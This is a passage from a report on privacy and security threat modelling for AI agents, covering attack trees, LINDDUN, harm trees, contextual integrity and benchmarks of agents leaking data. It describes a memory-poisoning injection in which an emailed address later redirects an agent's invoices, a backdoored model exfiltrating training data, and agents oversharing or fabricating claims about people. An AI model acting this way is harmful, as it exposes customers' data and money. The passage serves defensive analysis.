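| A month later, it retrieves the address | Memory | Ignore contact details that came from customers' emails |
| It sends the invoices | Tool Execution | Send invoices only to approved addresses |

All four steps are necessary, so a reliable defence at any one of them stops the attack. Chu concludes that an agent needs a defence at every layer, because a rational attacker will choose an undefended one. The tree supports the more precise rule that every *route* to the attacker's goal needs a reliable defence at at least one of its necessary steps. An undefended layer is dangerous if it offers a route around the existing defences. For example, someone who took over the assistant's control panel could add their own address to the approved list.

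Going through the layers after drawing the tree can reveal routes that the analyst missed, and Schneider uses MAESTRO's layers for that final check.

Annotating the steps also helps the developer choose a second defence. Schneider recommends at least two independent controls for every important step. Two filters that both use a language model to read the same email may miss the same injection, even if the developer counts them as separate layers. A filter on the email and a fixed list of approved addresses have less in common, so they are less likely to fail together. In *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations*, Schneider discusses testing whether the controls on a tree work.

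The tree should also record how long an attacker can wait between steps. If the business deletes its logs after 30 days and the false address stays in memory for six weeks, the developer can find out where the invoices went but not which email the address came from. Storing the source and date with each memory would let the developer identify the email, but it would also mean keeping information about customers for longer.

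## Which privacy harms do security threat models miss?

Keeping customers' words for longer can harm them even if nobody attacks the business. A security threat model usually has no category for that kind of harm.

### Harm without a breach

A business can keep its data confidential and still harm the people the data describes. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, points out that processing personal data can itself put people's rights at risk, even when it is authorised, and that this risk is separate from the risk of a breach.

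Sometimes the harm comes from the company that runs the product. The teaching guide *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* describes a secure product that lets no outsider see its users' data but collects their location around the clock without needing it.

People can also misuse data they have permission to see. In an example from MDN's *Privacy threat modeling*, part of a reference site for web developers, customers create accounts to buy products. Months later, the company uses their purchase histories to train a recommendation model and send targeted marketing, without telling them or letting them opt out.

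Inference alone can cause a privacy harm. NIST's *Question 2*, part of an example threat model for genetic data, considers samples sent to a technician known to work on a particular disease. The technician has to receive the samples, so NIST finds no problem with the disclosure itself. But the choice of technician could link a sample, and therefore its donor, to the disease.

According to MDN, such events can cause a person to lose money or work, reputation, solitude, the freedom to act without fear of monitoring, or physical safety. The business may not notice any of these losses. A business can often pass a security risk to a specialist supplier, but MDN warns that giving personal data to a third party doesn't necessarily transfer the privacy risk and may add to it. The booking assistant sends customers' emails to Anthropic, so the developer has one more organisation to account for, however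 good Anthropic's security is.

### LINDDUN's seven types of threat

Researchers at KU Leuven developed LINDDUN, which gives privacy analysts a checklist much as STRIDE does for security analysts. The definitions here paraphrase *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* and MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools*.

| Type | Meaning | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Connecting data or actions to learn more about a person or group | A shopping agent combines purchases from several sites into a profile of one buyer |
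| Identifying | Learning who somebody is when they expected to be anonymous | A research agent works out who wrote an unsigned review from its dates and details |
| Non-repudiation | Being able to prove that a person did something they may need to deny | A search agent's log shows that a woman looked for an abortion clinic where abortion is illegal |
| Detecting | Learning something from the fact that data exists, without reading it | A clinic's agent replies that a named person's file is restricted |
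| Data disclosure | Exposing, collecting or sharing personal data without authority or need | A scheduling agent sends a whole diary to a tool that needs to know about one free hour |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Giving people too little information about their data, or too little control over it | A note-taking agent records people in a meeting who don't know it is there |
| Non-compliance | Breaking data protection law, or managing data too poorly to follow it | A recruitment agent keeps rejected applicants' CVs past the legal limit |

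Data disclosure comes closest to a loss of confidentiality, but it also covers excessive collection by people entitled to the data. Non-compliance mainly threatens the organisation, which may have to pay a fine.

LINDDUN treats non-repudiation as a privacy threat, which conflicts directly with STRIDE. A STRIDE analyst wants a log that ties each refund to the person who prompted it, so that nobody can deny responsibility. A LINDDUN analyst sees the same log as lasting evidence about that person. To satisfy both, a developer could keep detailed payment records and delete the surrounding conversation much sooner.

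LINDDUN's knowledge base presents each threat type as a "threat tree". Liao and colleagues explain that these trees refine each type into more specific characteristics, which are conditions that contribute to the threat. NIST's genetic example has the code L.2.2.1, which places it on the linking tree's branch for profiling an individual. That position classifies the threat but doesn't show who does what, or in which order. Unlike an attack tree, a threat tree gives the analyst no costs to add up and no easiest path to find. To compare defences against a threat found with LINDDUN, the analyst still has to draw a tree of the steps that lead to it.

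### The booking assistant, type by type

The next table is this report's own analysis. It applies the seven types to the deployment that Van hamme and colleagues describe and compares the results with the nine impact scenarios in their MATRA assessment.

| Type | What could happen | Covered by the nine scenarios? |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | The assistant sees that two bookings under different names share a phone number, and saves a note that they belong to one person | No |
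| Identifying | The developer asks who sent an anonymous complaint, and the assistant matches its details to a booking | No |
| Non-repudiation | Session logs prove years later that a customer booked a counselling session | No |
| Detecting | A stranger asks to move a named person's booking, and the wording of the refusal confirms that this person is a customer | No |
| Data disclosure | The assistant mentions one customer's booking in a reply to another | Only theft by an attacker (IS6) |
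| Unawareness and unintervenability | Customers don't know that a model reads their emails, and can't see or delete what the assistant remembers | No |
| Non-compliance | The assistant keeps remarks about customers' disabilities without a lawful reason | Only as a reason to rate theft High (IS6) |

Only IS6, the theft of customers' records, clearly overlaps with LINDDUN. IS9, in which the assistant's messages trick customers, also harms them, but through fraud. LINDDUN, in turn, wouldn't lead an analyst to the heavy query that stalls the website (IS5) or to weakened security settings (IS7), so it can't replace the security assessment.

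MATRA leaves privacy to other methods, so most of these gaps are not mistakes. But its scope includes accidents, and one gap falls within it. The published impact table rates accidental corruption of the database but marks accidental loss of its confidentiality as not applicable, even though an assistant that can cancel the wrong bookings by mistake can surely also include the wrong booking in a reply.

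The LINDDUN table gives one example of each threat type and doesn't rate them, so it doesn't show which threats matter most. A thorough analyst would go through the whole data flow diagram, either one element at a time or one interaction at a time, as in *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation* by Sion, Wuyts and colleagues.

### Why security methods don't prompt for these harms

An attack tree can represent a privacy harm as easily as a theft. Suppose a customer mentions a disability while asking about one booking, and later gets worse service because of it. The tree needs a single SAND node:

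- A customer gets worse service because of a disability (SAND)
  - The assistant saves the remark in its memory
  - It retrieves the remark while handling an unrelated booking
  - The remark affects how the business treats the customer

No step involves an attacker, but the developer can still rate each step and attach a defence to it. For example, deleting such remarks after each stay would block the second step.

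Somebody has to think of the root, however, and MATRA's questions would probably not lead them to it. Those questions concern harm to the business from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. In this example, the assistant stores a true remark and only the business reads it, so none of the three properties is lost, and the business may not be harmed. The operator also answers the questions, and would have to name their own ordinary conduct as the threat.

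A threat model that adds accidents to its list of threat sources still misses privacy harms that occur when the model does what the developer set it up to do. MATRA's accident trees, for example, begin with unexpected model behaviour. STRIDE has a similar limit, because its information disclosure category covers people who see data without permission.

An analyst could treat the operator as an insider threat, since MATRA's list of threat sources, taken from NIST, includes privileged insiders. That would work for an employee who looks up a former partner's bookings, but it fits badly when a well-meaning developer thinks the assistant's memory is a convenience for customers. *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* describes a method called Models of Applied Privacy, which uses cards describing imagined people to bring such cases to mind, including a developer who wrongly believes they are handling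 personal data properly. The guide adds that people without malicious intent can sometimes pose the highest risk to users.

### Harm trees

De and Le Métayer published PRIAM, a privacy risk assessment method, in 2016. As Liao and colleagues summarise it, the analyst draws a "harm tree" with harm, rather than an attacker's goal, at the root, "feared events" in the middle and weaknesses at the leaves. Here is an invented example for the booking business.

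- A customer loses their job after their employer learns that they see a counsellor (harm)
  - The employer reads a booking confirmation (feared event)
    - The assistant sends confirmations to a shared work address (weakness)
    - Confirmations name the service booked (weakness)
  - The employer learns that the person is a customer (feared event)
    - The assistant words its refusals differently when the named person has a booking (weakness)

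The first event requires both of the weaknesses under it, so they belong under an AND node. Either event is enough to cause the harm, so the root is an OR node. The root makes the analyst consider a particular person's life. It also connects an ordinary email with a detecting threat, which a security assessment would probably consider separately, if at all.

The leaves also differ from those of an attack tree. "Confirmations name the service booked" describes a property of the system, which the developer can check and change. It isn't a step that someone carries out, so the analyst can't meaningfully assign it hours of work or a chance of success, but could still estimate how often the feared events occur.

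According to Liao and colleagues, PRIAM is weak at finding threats because it collects a description of the system but doesn't work through it systematically. The analyst has to think of the feared events. LINDDUN is better at that stage, so the two methods complement each other. LINDDUN's seven threat types suggest feared events, and PRIAM's harm tree connects them to consequences for people.

Three other collections offer more prompts. Solove's taxonomy of privacy classifies harms and violations, and researchers have used it to link abstract threats to concrete harms when deciding which to address first. MITRE's PANOPTIC has two taxonomies, one of contextual domains and one of privacy activities. PLOT4AI is a deck of 138 cards about AI threats and also covers topics such as safety, accessibility and human rights. The cards contain specific questions, including some about children, whom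 developers might forget if they assumed all users were adults. Liao and colleagues note that none of the three shows an analyst how to derive threats from a particular system's design.

### How the hospital tree scores a privacy attack

The attack trees for the hospital assistant show that security analysts can include privacy attacks when they know about them. Nagaraja and Bahsi include membership inference as a path to the goal of leaking patient records. They note that it can breach confidentiality even if the attacker reconstructs none of the record.

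The scoring is less successful. Membership inference gets a base score of 7.5, the same as taking over a user's session and extracting information from patient records. Impact is assigned to the root of the attack tree, so it is the same whether the attacker learns one fact about one patient or reads many full records.

An analyst could give membership inference its own root and rate the loss of confidentiality as low instead of high. This would reduce the impact from 3.60 to 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41. With an exploitability of 3.89, the base score would be 5.3. That seems reasonable for a model trained on all of a large hospital's patients, since the attacker learns only that somebody was a patient there, but it would be far too low for a model trained only on an HIV clinic's patients. The harm depends on what the people in the data set have in common, and none of the factors in this CVSS calculation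 measures that.

The score of 7.5 also applies only if the model has memorised patient data. Nagaraja and Bahsi make this an assumption of the scenario because the exploitability factors can't represent it. A reader who sees only the final score wouldn't know that the attack depends on memorisation.

An earlier assessment of the same assistant, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, rates impact from 1 (no clinical harm) to 5 (life-threatening harm or system-wide failure). Telling a stranger about a patient's HIV infection may cause no clinical harm, so it would score 1 on a literal reading of the scale.

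The same scale also leaves out part of a risk that the assessment does rate. If memory from one patient's session leaks into another's, a clinician may act on the wrong history. The assessment gives this a 3 for impact, partly because an audit or intervention can often reverse the effects. But if the second patient reads the first patient's information, the hospital can't undo that disclosure, even if it corrects the treatment plan. The omission is partly a matter of scope, because the study treats record leakage as a separate goal and does not score it in detail. A hospital that used the scale for that goal would still have to devise its own way to rate privacy harm.

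### Contextual integrity

Whether sharing information is harmful often depends on who receives it and why. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built her 2004 theory of privacy, contextual integrity, on this idea. In this theory, privacy is the appropriate flow of information, and a flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its context.

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five parameters that describe a flow: the data subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information moves. All five have to fit the context's norms. Suppose a customer tells the booking assistant that they use a wheelchair and need step-free access. The assistant may pass this to the venue so staff can prepare a room. If it told another guest, the recipient would be wrong. If it sent the venue the customer's medical history, the type of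 information would be wrong. If the venue kept the remark for marketing, it would break the terms on which the customer shared it, even though the recipient and the information were appropriate.

A data flow diagram shows the sender and recipient of each flow. An analyst could check contextual integrity by labeling each flow with the other three parameters and asking whether the data subject would expect that combination. The diagram shows the same flow for the wheelchair remark whether the venue uses it to prepare a room or to sell something, so the analyst needs to write down the terms of the flow.

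Contextual integrity doesn't supply the norms. According to *Privacy Conductor*, some researchers have taken them from legislation, while others have surveyed people about hypothetical situations. People may disagree, and the developer still has to choose. The theory also focuses on information flows, so it is less useful when a customer can't find out what the assistant remembers or have it deleted. LINDDUN covers that problem more directly.

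### Agents that share too much

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether agents respect contextual integrity when nobody attacks them. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 agents 117 tasks in a simulated workspace with a messenger, calendar, to-do list and other applications. In each task, the agent could see both information it had to share with a recipient and information it had to leave out.

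On average, the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of the tasks. The rates ranged from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also included the required information most often. Some agents leaked less because they attempted fewer tasks. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of all tasks but refused 41.9% of them, so its rate among the tasks it attempted was 32.4%.

The leaks vary widely in seriousness. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send Nora a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list. The model sent all 12 items, including ones about a plumber, a vet and a dry-cleaner. The request was ambiguous, and many people would find this leak merely awkward. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three people into an update for a colleague. The main results count both as leaks, without distinguishing them by seriousness.

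The second experiment, in *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used newer models and more demanding work. It tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks in 11 applications, including email, shared documents and a booking service. The researchers checked that the agent could complete each task without the protected information. In one example, a recruiter asked for an update about a job candidate, and an agent using GPT-6 Astra included a sensitive background-check record in a message to the hiring manager.

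In a single run of each task, leakage ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Running each task five times raised the share of tasks that leaked at least once by 4 to 19 percentage points. Leakage also varied greatly with the type of information.

| Information | Average leakage across the 12 agents |
|---|---|
| Credit-card information | 17.1% |
| US social security numbers | 29.4% |
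| Booking details | 76.5% |
| Personal preferences | 84.7% |

The agents were much better at withholding data that is sensitive almost everywhere, such as card numbers, than at withholding data whose sensitivity depends on the recipient. This weakness puts the booking business at risk because its database consists largely of booking details. The combination closest to the booking assistant, OpenClaw with Claude Opus 5, leaked data in 43.6% of tasks in a single run and in 58.0% of tasks at least once in five runs. The same model leaked less in Claude Code, so the developer's choice of agent software also affects leakage.

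These rates are too high to use as everyday likelihoods. Guo and colleagues worded the instructions to create opportunities for oversharing, such as by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which another agent had leaked. Goel and Gurevych also searched for scenarios that made other models leak, and advise using their results to compare agents, not to predict leaks in real use. If one in twenty of the booking assistant's tasks resembled those in *AgentCIScope*, and the rest never leaked, a rate of 43.6% would mean a leak in about 2% of all tasks, or about four leaks a day for a business answering two hundred emails a day. The one-in-twenty figure is invented, but the example shows why a rating of "not applicable" for accidental disclosure needs a better justification.

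The norms are another weak point. In *Capable but Careless*, two people checked a sample of the outputs and agreed closely with the automatic scoring, but this mostly shows that the scoring can recognise the listed items, not that most people would object to sharing them. Guo and colleagues tried to limit this problem by keeping only information that a language model judged inappropriate to share under three different attitudes to privacy, and by having a model check each case against privacy rules. A survey of real users would be stronger evidence.

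*CI-Work* (2026), a study of agents in company workflows, found that users' instructions could, even unintentionally, make agents leak more sensitive information while leaving out more of what the recipient needed.

Goel and Gurevych tested simple defences on three models. One defence required the agent to name the recipient, and the norms for sharing with that recipient, before writing anything. Leakage among attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of outputs containing the required information rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. Another defence used a separate model, which had no access to the task, to remove sensitive material from each finished message. Leakage across all tasks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages containing what the recipient needed also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%. Without the context, the separate model could only remove whatever looked sensitive,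 which often included information the user had asked the agent to send.

The instruction to name the recipient first is easy to add to the booking assistant and worth including, but it depends on the model's judgement. Limiting the assistant's queries to the customer whose email it is answering would make theft harder and would also stop it from taking another customer's booking out of the database by mistake. The limit would do nothing about a remark the assistant already holds about the customer it is writing to, or about how long it keeps that remark.

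## How has privacy threat modelling been adapted to AI agents?

LINDDUN's seven threat types can describe a remark that the booking assistant keeps for too long. But the method was not designed for language models, so the analyst has to work out what "linking" or "detecting" means for a prompt, a training set or an agent's memory. In March 2026, Liao and colleagues at Huawei and KU Leuven published an extension for software engineers who lack the expertise to do this. It keeps the seven types and adds conditions and examples under them.

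### Who learns what from whom

The researchers searched leading security, privacy and machine-learning conferences for papers from 2023 to 2026 whose abstracts mentioned privacy and language or generative models, then added others from surveys and by hand. They sorted the attacks by who receives the information and what that party can access, which gave six attacker models. "Attacker" is a loose term here, since it includes a provider that merely collects more information than it needs.

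| Attacker model | Who learns what | Invented example | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-to-system | The system's operator learns from users' prompts, including facts they never stated | A model's supplier infers a customer's illness from several emails | 13% |
| System-to-user | A user gets training data, hidden instructions or other people's conversations out of the answers | A customer receives another customer's details | 45% |
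| Pre-training to fine-tuning | Somebody who trains an existing model further recovers data from its original training | A developer retrains a downloaded model until it recites strangers' phone numbers | 13% |
| System-to-agent | The maker of a malicious model gets data from the application that uses it | A backdoored model gives its maker the support emails on which a business later trained it | 4% |
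| Agent-to-system | Outside tools, other agents or intruders receive data that the agent can reach | The assistant sends a venue a customer's whole booking history | 13% |
| Residual | Parties that share a computation read personal data from its intermediate results | One user of a shared server recovers another's prompt from its cache | 24% |

Nearly half of the papers concern what a user can extract from a model's answers. Only eight concern an agent passing data to outsiders, the leak that matters most to the booking business. The search may explain part of this gap. Liao and colleagues note that their keywords could miss attacks described in terms such as "data exfiltration" or "AI agents", and they excluded papers mainly about security. These counts show what privacy researchers have published, which may be quite different from what leaks in practice.

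One attacker model usually involves several LINDDUN threat types. If the assistant sends a venue a customer's whole history, that is data disclosure. It is also linking if the venue can match the history to its own records, and unawareness if the customer never finds out.

### A chatbot for employees

The researchers' other source was an open-source chatbot that answers employees' questions about company policy and their own records, such as their remaining holiday days. Three of the researchers drew its data flow diagram and applied the original LINDDUN to one interaction at a time. Two industry practitioners reviewed the results.

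The analysis found 127 threats. For example, an employee who is unsure what the chatbot needs may tell it too much. The company that supplies the model may combine many questions forwarded by the chatbot into a profile and sell it. Stored voice recordings and session identifiers may stop an employee from denying that they asked about something sensitive.

Most of the threats fitted LINDDUN without changes. For the rest, the researchers agreed on nine characteristics to add to LINDDUN's threat trees.

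| LINDDUN type | New characteristic | Invented example in the booking business |
|---|---|---|
| Data disclosure | Reversible intermediate data | Someone reconstructs emails from the numerical form in which a search index stores them |
| Data disclosure | Fabrication | The assistant invents a complaint about a customer, and the developer believes it |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Access to training data (1) and to made-up data (2) | A customer can't find out what a model learned or invented about them |
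| Unawareness and unintervenability | Correction or erasure of training data (3) and of made-up data (4) | The developer deletes the false complaint, and the model invents it again |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | Interference with personal decisions (5) | The assistant talks a distressed customer into cancelling a counselling session |
| Non-compliance | Breach of the EU's AI Act | The business ignores a duty that the Act places on it |
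| Non-compliance | Departure from AI standards and good practice | Nobody tests the assistant before it starts answering customers |

Some data is reversible, meaning that the original information can be recovered from it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a developer who sees only numbers may assume they are anonymous and protect them less carefully. Researchers have recovered the original text from such lists, and training records from the signals that computers exchange when they train a model together. Liao and colleagues say that leaks of this kind require "substantial extensions" to LINDDUN, but only one of their nine characteristics is specifically about them.

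Fabrication matters because privacy methods mostly assume that the data is true. An invented complaint reveals nothing about the customer, but it can still make them lose a booking. It is also hard to correct, because there may be no stored record to change.

Interference with personal decisions is the threat least obviously related to privacy. Liao and colleagues cite news reports of chatbots that encouraged people to leave a partner or harm themselves. They also imagine a company chatbot telling an employee that a holiday is approved and later denying it. Solove's taxonomy gives a precedent for calling interference with private decisions a privacy harm. The holiday example fits less well, since the main problem is an unreliable record. The employee would want the kind of log that LINDDUN treats as a non-repudiation threat.

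*The Right Tool for the Job* (2026), a paper on choosing privacy defences for generative AI, divides LINDDUN's seven types into hard and soft privacy threats. The first five are hard and concern properties such as anonymity and confidentiality, while the last two are soft and concern transparency, people's control over their data, and compliance. Seven of the nine new characteristics are in the soft types. By this analysis, language models mostly make it harder for people to know about, correct and control data about themselves, even though nearly all the papers in the review were about attackers extracting data.

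### What the 9% measures

Liao and colleagues tested the extension on a more complex system, an assistant on a phone or laptop that works with other agents in the cloud. The assistant books travel, orders food, writes messages and remembers the user's preferences. They found 98 threats and didn't need to add any more characteristics. Only nine of the threats depended on the characteristics the extension had added. They take this as support for extending an existing method instead of inventing another.

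The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysts used LINDDUN both to find the threats and to define the categories. Analysts who go through a diagram with LINDDUN's list will mostly find threats it describes. They are most likely to overlook threats that fit none of its characteristics, and overlooked threats can't appear in the 98. The analysts also left out interactions they had already analysed in the chatbot study, and the percentage depends on how finely they divided the threats.

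The 9% measures how often the analysts needed a new label, and some of those nine threats could be among the most serious. It doesn't show that the original LINDDUN would have led somebody to the other 89. Those threats fit old characteristics, but the analysts were using the new version, with its examples, and had just spent a long time studying attacks on language models. Analysts can miss a threat even when a category covers it. For example, prompt injection fits under tampering in STRIDE, but the STRIDE-based analysis of the email system missed it.

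This makes the examples potentially more useful than the nine characteristics. The extended knowledge base has 100 examples, including 36 from the assistant study, and an engineer can filter it to show only what applies to chatbots or to agents. Almost all characteristics have an example, but those under non-compliance do not, so the two new ones in that category give an engineer little more than a reminder to read the AI Act and the relevant standards.

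Three academic and two industry experts validated the results. All participants were directly involved in the study, and no independent team repeated the analysis. A better test would have one group of outside engineers analyse an agent with the original LINDDUN and another group analyse the same agent with the extension, then compare their findings with a list of problems that neither group has seen.

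The paper also has some small inconsistencies. It gives the number of reviewed papers as both 58 and 65, perhaps because the researchers excluded some at a late stage. The threats in the two case studies add up to 225, but the stated total is 224. The pre-training to fine-tuning model has a 13% share but only two papers listed, about 3% of 58. One paper listed as evidence of leaking training data, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compares models' answers with opinion polls and isn't about privacy attacks. These problems don't change the nine characteristics, but they are a reason not to rely on the percentages.

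### A separate list of attacks

In *PriMod4AI*, Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026) argue that LINDDUN does not cover attacks on trained models, such as membership inference and model inversion, and they put these in a separate list. Their tool, which they presented at a workshop in February 2026, uses a language model to search for both LINDDUN's threats and the attacks on this list.

The analyst first turns the data flow diagram into one record for each flow, giving its source, destination, data type, data sensitivity, and stage in the AI system's life cycle. For each flow, the software searches LINDDUN's knowledge base and the separate attack list for the seven most relevant passages and adds them to a prompt. The model then names the threats to that flow. For each threat, it must give a reason, the closest LINDDUN type, the stage at which the threat occurs, and which of the two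 sources it came from.

Savaliya and colleagues tried this on a face authentication system with eight data flows and a self-driving car system with 14. They ran it with two openly available models, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1, and compared the results with those of PILLAR, an older tool that also uses a language model to apply LINDDUN. Before the comparison, a person removed irrelevant threats from PILLAR's output.

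The table below gives three measures. Recall is the share of PILLAR's findings the new tool reproduced. Coverage is the average share of LINDDUN's seven threat types the new tool reported for a flow. Overlap is the number of types both tools reported for a flow, divided by the number either reported. The rows for a tool that always reports all seven types are hypothetical, calculated from the paper's formulas.

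| System | Tool | Recall | Coverage | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face authentication | PriMod4AI with GPT-OSS | 85.0% | 82.1% | 0.642 |
| Face authentication | PriMod4AI with Llama 3.1 | 77.5% | 73.2% | 0.617 |
| Face authentication | All seven types every time | 100% | 100% | 0.714 |
| Self-driving car | PriMod4AI with GPT-OSS | 85.2% | 81.1% | 0.726 |
| Self-driving car | PriMod4AI with Llama 3.1 | 80.2% | 71.3% | 0.686 |
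| Self-driving car | All seven types every time | 100% | 100% | 0.826 |

A tool that reported every type for every flow, without looking at the system, would beat PriMod4AI on all three measures. Scores on these measures rise when a tool names many types and hardly fall when it raises false alarms, so they can't show that the tool's findings are right. Savaliya and colleagues say that PILLAR is a point of comparison, not a correct answer.

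It is also unclear which model did better on the face system, because the recall and coverage figures for Llama and GPT-OSS are swapped between the paper's flow-by-flow results and its summary.

For attacks on the model itself, GPT-OSS listed nine categories in the face system and 11 in the car, while Llama listed five and seven. No expert judged which of these were real. The researchers instead measured how often the two models' outputs matched on whether a threat was present, which was 78.2% of the time for the face system and 71.5% for the car. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, as 0.75 and 0.69.

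Those two kappas can't be right. Kappa is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 78.2% of yes-or-no questions, their shares of yes answers can differ by at most 21.8 percentage points. Chance agreement is then at least 47.6%, and kappa is at most (0.782 − 0.476) / (1 − 0.476), or about 0.58. For the car, the maximum kappa is about 0.47. Even a correct kappa would show only that the models are consistent with each other, and they may well make the same mistakes because both get their background from the same two lists.

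### Does LINDDUN cover membership inference?

The two groups disagree partly because they mean different things by "cover". Liao and colleagues define detecting as deducing a person's involvement through observation, which describes membership inference very well. They classify membership inference as detecting and the reconstruction of training data as data disclosure. Savaliya and colleagues say LINDDUN leaves such attacks out, but they match every entry on their separate list to the closest LINDDUN type. In their sample output, their tool classifies a model inversion attack as "disclosure of information".

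However, a LINDDUN analyst usually looks at one data flow at a time. When a user asks a hospital's model a question, the diagram shows the question going in and the answer coming out, but not the patient whose record helped train the model two years earlier. An analyst who already knows about membership inference can file it under LINDDUN's "detecting" category, but nothing in the diagram would lead other analysts to it.

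Savaliya and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on trained models don't correspond to particular data flows. Yet their tool still prompts its model about one flow at a time, with instructions to leave out any AI-specific threat that doesn't apply to that flow. A simpler remedy is to draw the training data as a data store, with an arrow from it to the trained model, and to treat every answer as a possible leak from that store. Either way of classifying the attack would then work.

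Several of the 30 entries in the separate list overlap, such as two for poisoning and two for extracting training data. Others, such as malicious code generation, aren't attacks on a trained model. The source cited for "critical data removal" is a paper about detecting faces quickly on phones. More importantly for the booking assistant, the list has no entry for prompt injection, poisoned memory or misused tools. PriMod4AI adapts privacy analysis to trained models and barely covers agents, so the LINDDUN extension is the better starting point for an agent that runs on somebody else's model.

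### Rating the harm to people

Neither method helps much with deciding which threats to deal with first. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025) sets out a full procedure for that. Barberá, who also made the PLOT4AI cards, wrote it for the expert programme of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The views in it are hers, not necessarily the board's. She intends it to complement the impact assessment that EU law requires for some uses of personal data.

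The procedure starts from a library of 11 risks, each tied to articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Some concern training data, such as wrongly treating it as anonymous. Others concern the system in use, such as keeping data for too long, using it for a new purpose, or making important decisions about people without human review. The library puts membership inference in yet another category. If an attacker can work out that a student's record was in the training data, Barberá treats that as a sign that the data was misclassified as anonymous. This may be the most useful way for a business to classify the attack, because the GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data.

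The analyst then rates the probability and severity of each risk from 1 to 4. Probability is the average of seven scores, covering how often people use the system, how sensitive its setting is, whether similar systems have failed, outside conditions, robustness, data quality, and the skill of its operators. An average of up to 1.5 means unlikely, up to 2.5 low, up to 3.5 high, and above 3.5 very high.

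Averaging can hide an obvious danger. Suppose an assistant scores 4 on each of three criteria because a business uses it every day, similar assistants often leak data, and it has no safeguards. If the setting scores 2 and the other three criteria score 1, the average is 17/7, or about 2.4, which counts as a low probability. The low scores for good data and stable outside conditions offset the high score for missing safeguards, though neither does anything to stop a leak. Barberá allows analysts to give some criteria more weight, and they should do so in this case.

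For severity, by contrast, seven of the 11 criteria are "stoppers", and the highest score among those seven becomes the final rating, whatever the average. The stoppers include the sensitivity of the data, the vulnerability of the people it describes, the number of people affected, and whether the harm is reversible. A matrix combines the two ratings.

| Severity | Risk if unlikely | Risk at low probability | Risk at high probability | Risk at very high probability |
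|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very limited | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Limited | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Significant | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| Very significant | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high |

A customer might tell the booking assistant that they use a wheelchair. Barberá's criteria, which concern harm to the customer, rate the severity of misusing this remark as very significant, the highest class. Health data gets the top score for sensitivity, and people with disabilities get the top score for vulnerability. MATRA might give the same misuse a low impact, because the business may lose nothing by it.

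Every risk in the last row is rated very high, so no filter, query limit or approval step can lower the rating by making misuse less likely. The developer could avoid the rating by never handling such remarks, but then nobody could arrange a step-free room. The rule makes sense as a warning to take health data seriously, but it is no more useful for choosing between defences than the hospital tree, where almost every branch scored 7.5. The developer would have to compare separately how likely misuse is with each defence.

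### Agents in Barberá's procedure

Barberá divides an agent's work into six phases: perception, reasoning, planning, memory, action and feedback. During planning, for example, the agent may send an outside service more data than the service needs, so she recommends filtering the data in each request. Sensitive details build up in memory over many sessions, so she recommends time limits on storage, automatic deletion, and letting users see and change what the agent has stored.

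Two of her recommendations can conflict. She recommends keeping auditable records of an agent's reasoning so that its decisions are easier to check, but those records may contain the same personal details that the limits on memory are meant to remove. A developer who follows both recommendations needs to set a deletion date for the records too.

She also considers who is responsible under the GDPR. The organisation that deploys an agent is typically the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. A company that supplies the model or a tool may be a processor, which acts on the controller's instructions, but it also becomes a controller if it keeps data for its own purposes, such as training. The developer of the booking assistant would therefore have to check what each supplier, starting with Anthropic, does with customers' emails.

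One of her three worked examples is an agent that books flights and hotels and manages its user's calendar. She lists risks and measures for it but doesn't score them, since she demonstrates scoring on a customer-service chatbot. Some of the risks are easy to miss in a security assessment, such as the agent favouring a booking platform's interests over the user's, or the user paying a higher price because of their profile.

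The example also exposes a gap in the library. Barberá notes that an agent might infer a health condition from somebody's travel patterns. She files this under the closest of the 11 risks, which concerns sensitive information in training data, although this agent isn't being trained. Liao and colleagues' user-to-system model describes the problem better because it includes facts that a system infers from what people tell it.

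In the travel example, the person giving the instructions is also the main data subject, so they can consent, correct the agent's memory and cancel a bad booking. The booking assistant's user is the developer, and the data subjects are customers who may not know that the assistant exists. A settings page for the assistant's memory would let the developer delete the wheelchair remark, but the customer couldn't use it. For customers, the developer would have to add a notice to the booking form and an address for requests, and somebody other than the assistant should probably read those requests.

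## How reliable are the resulting threat models?

Two developers could follow the same method for the same booking assistant and produce different threat models. How much to trust either one depends on whether people can use the method correctly, whether they find most of the threats, whether different analysts find the same ones, and whether their ratings of those threats match what later happens. Researchers have run controlled studies on all of these except the ratings. Most participants were students, and the older studies cover software without language models.

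### Reading and drawing attack trees

Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability*, tested 102 students at Leiden University. The 53 computer science students averaged about three years of programming experience, and the other 49, mostly students of law, governance and policy, averaged two and a half months. Both groups got the same 90-minute lecture, a quiz on reading attack-defense trees, and four weeks to draw their own. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the five topics.

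| Topic | Limited technical background | Computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 91% | 89% |
| Leaves | 40% | 70% |
| Defences | 51% | 61% |
| Levels of the tree | 26% | 37% |

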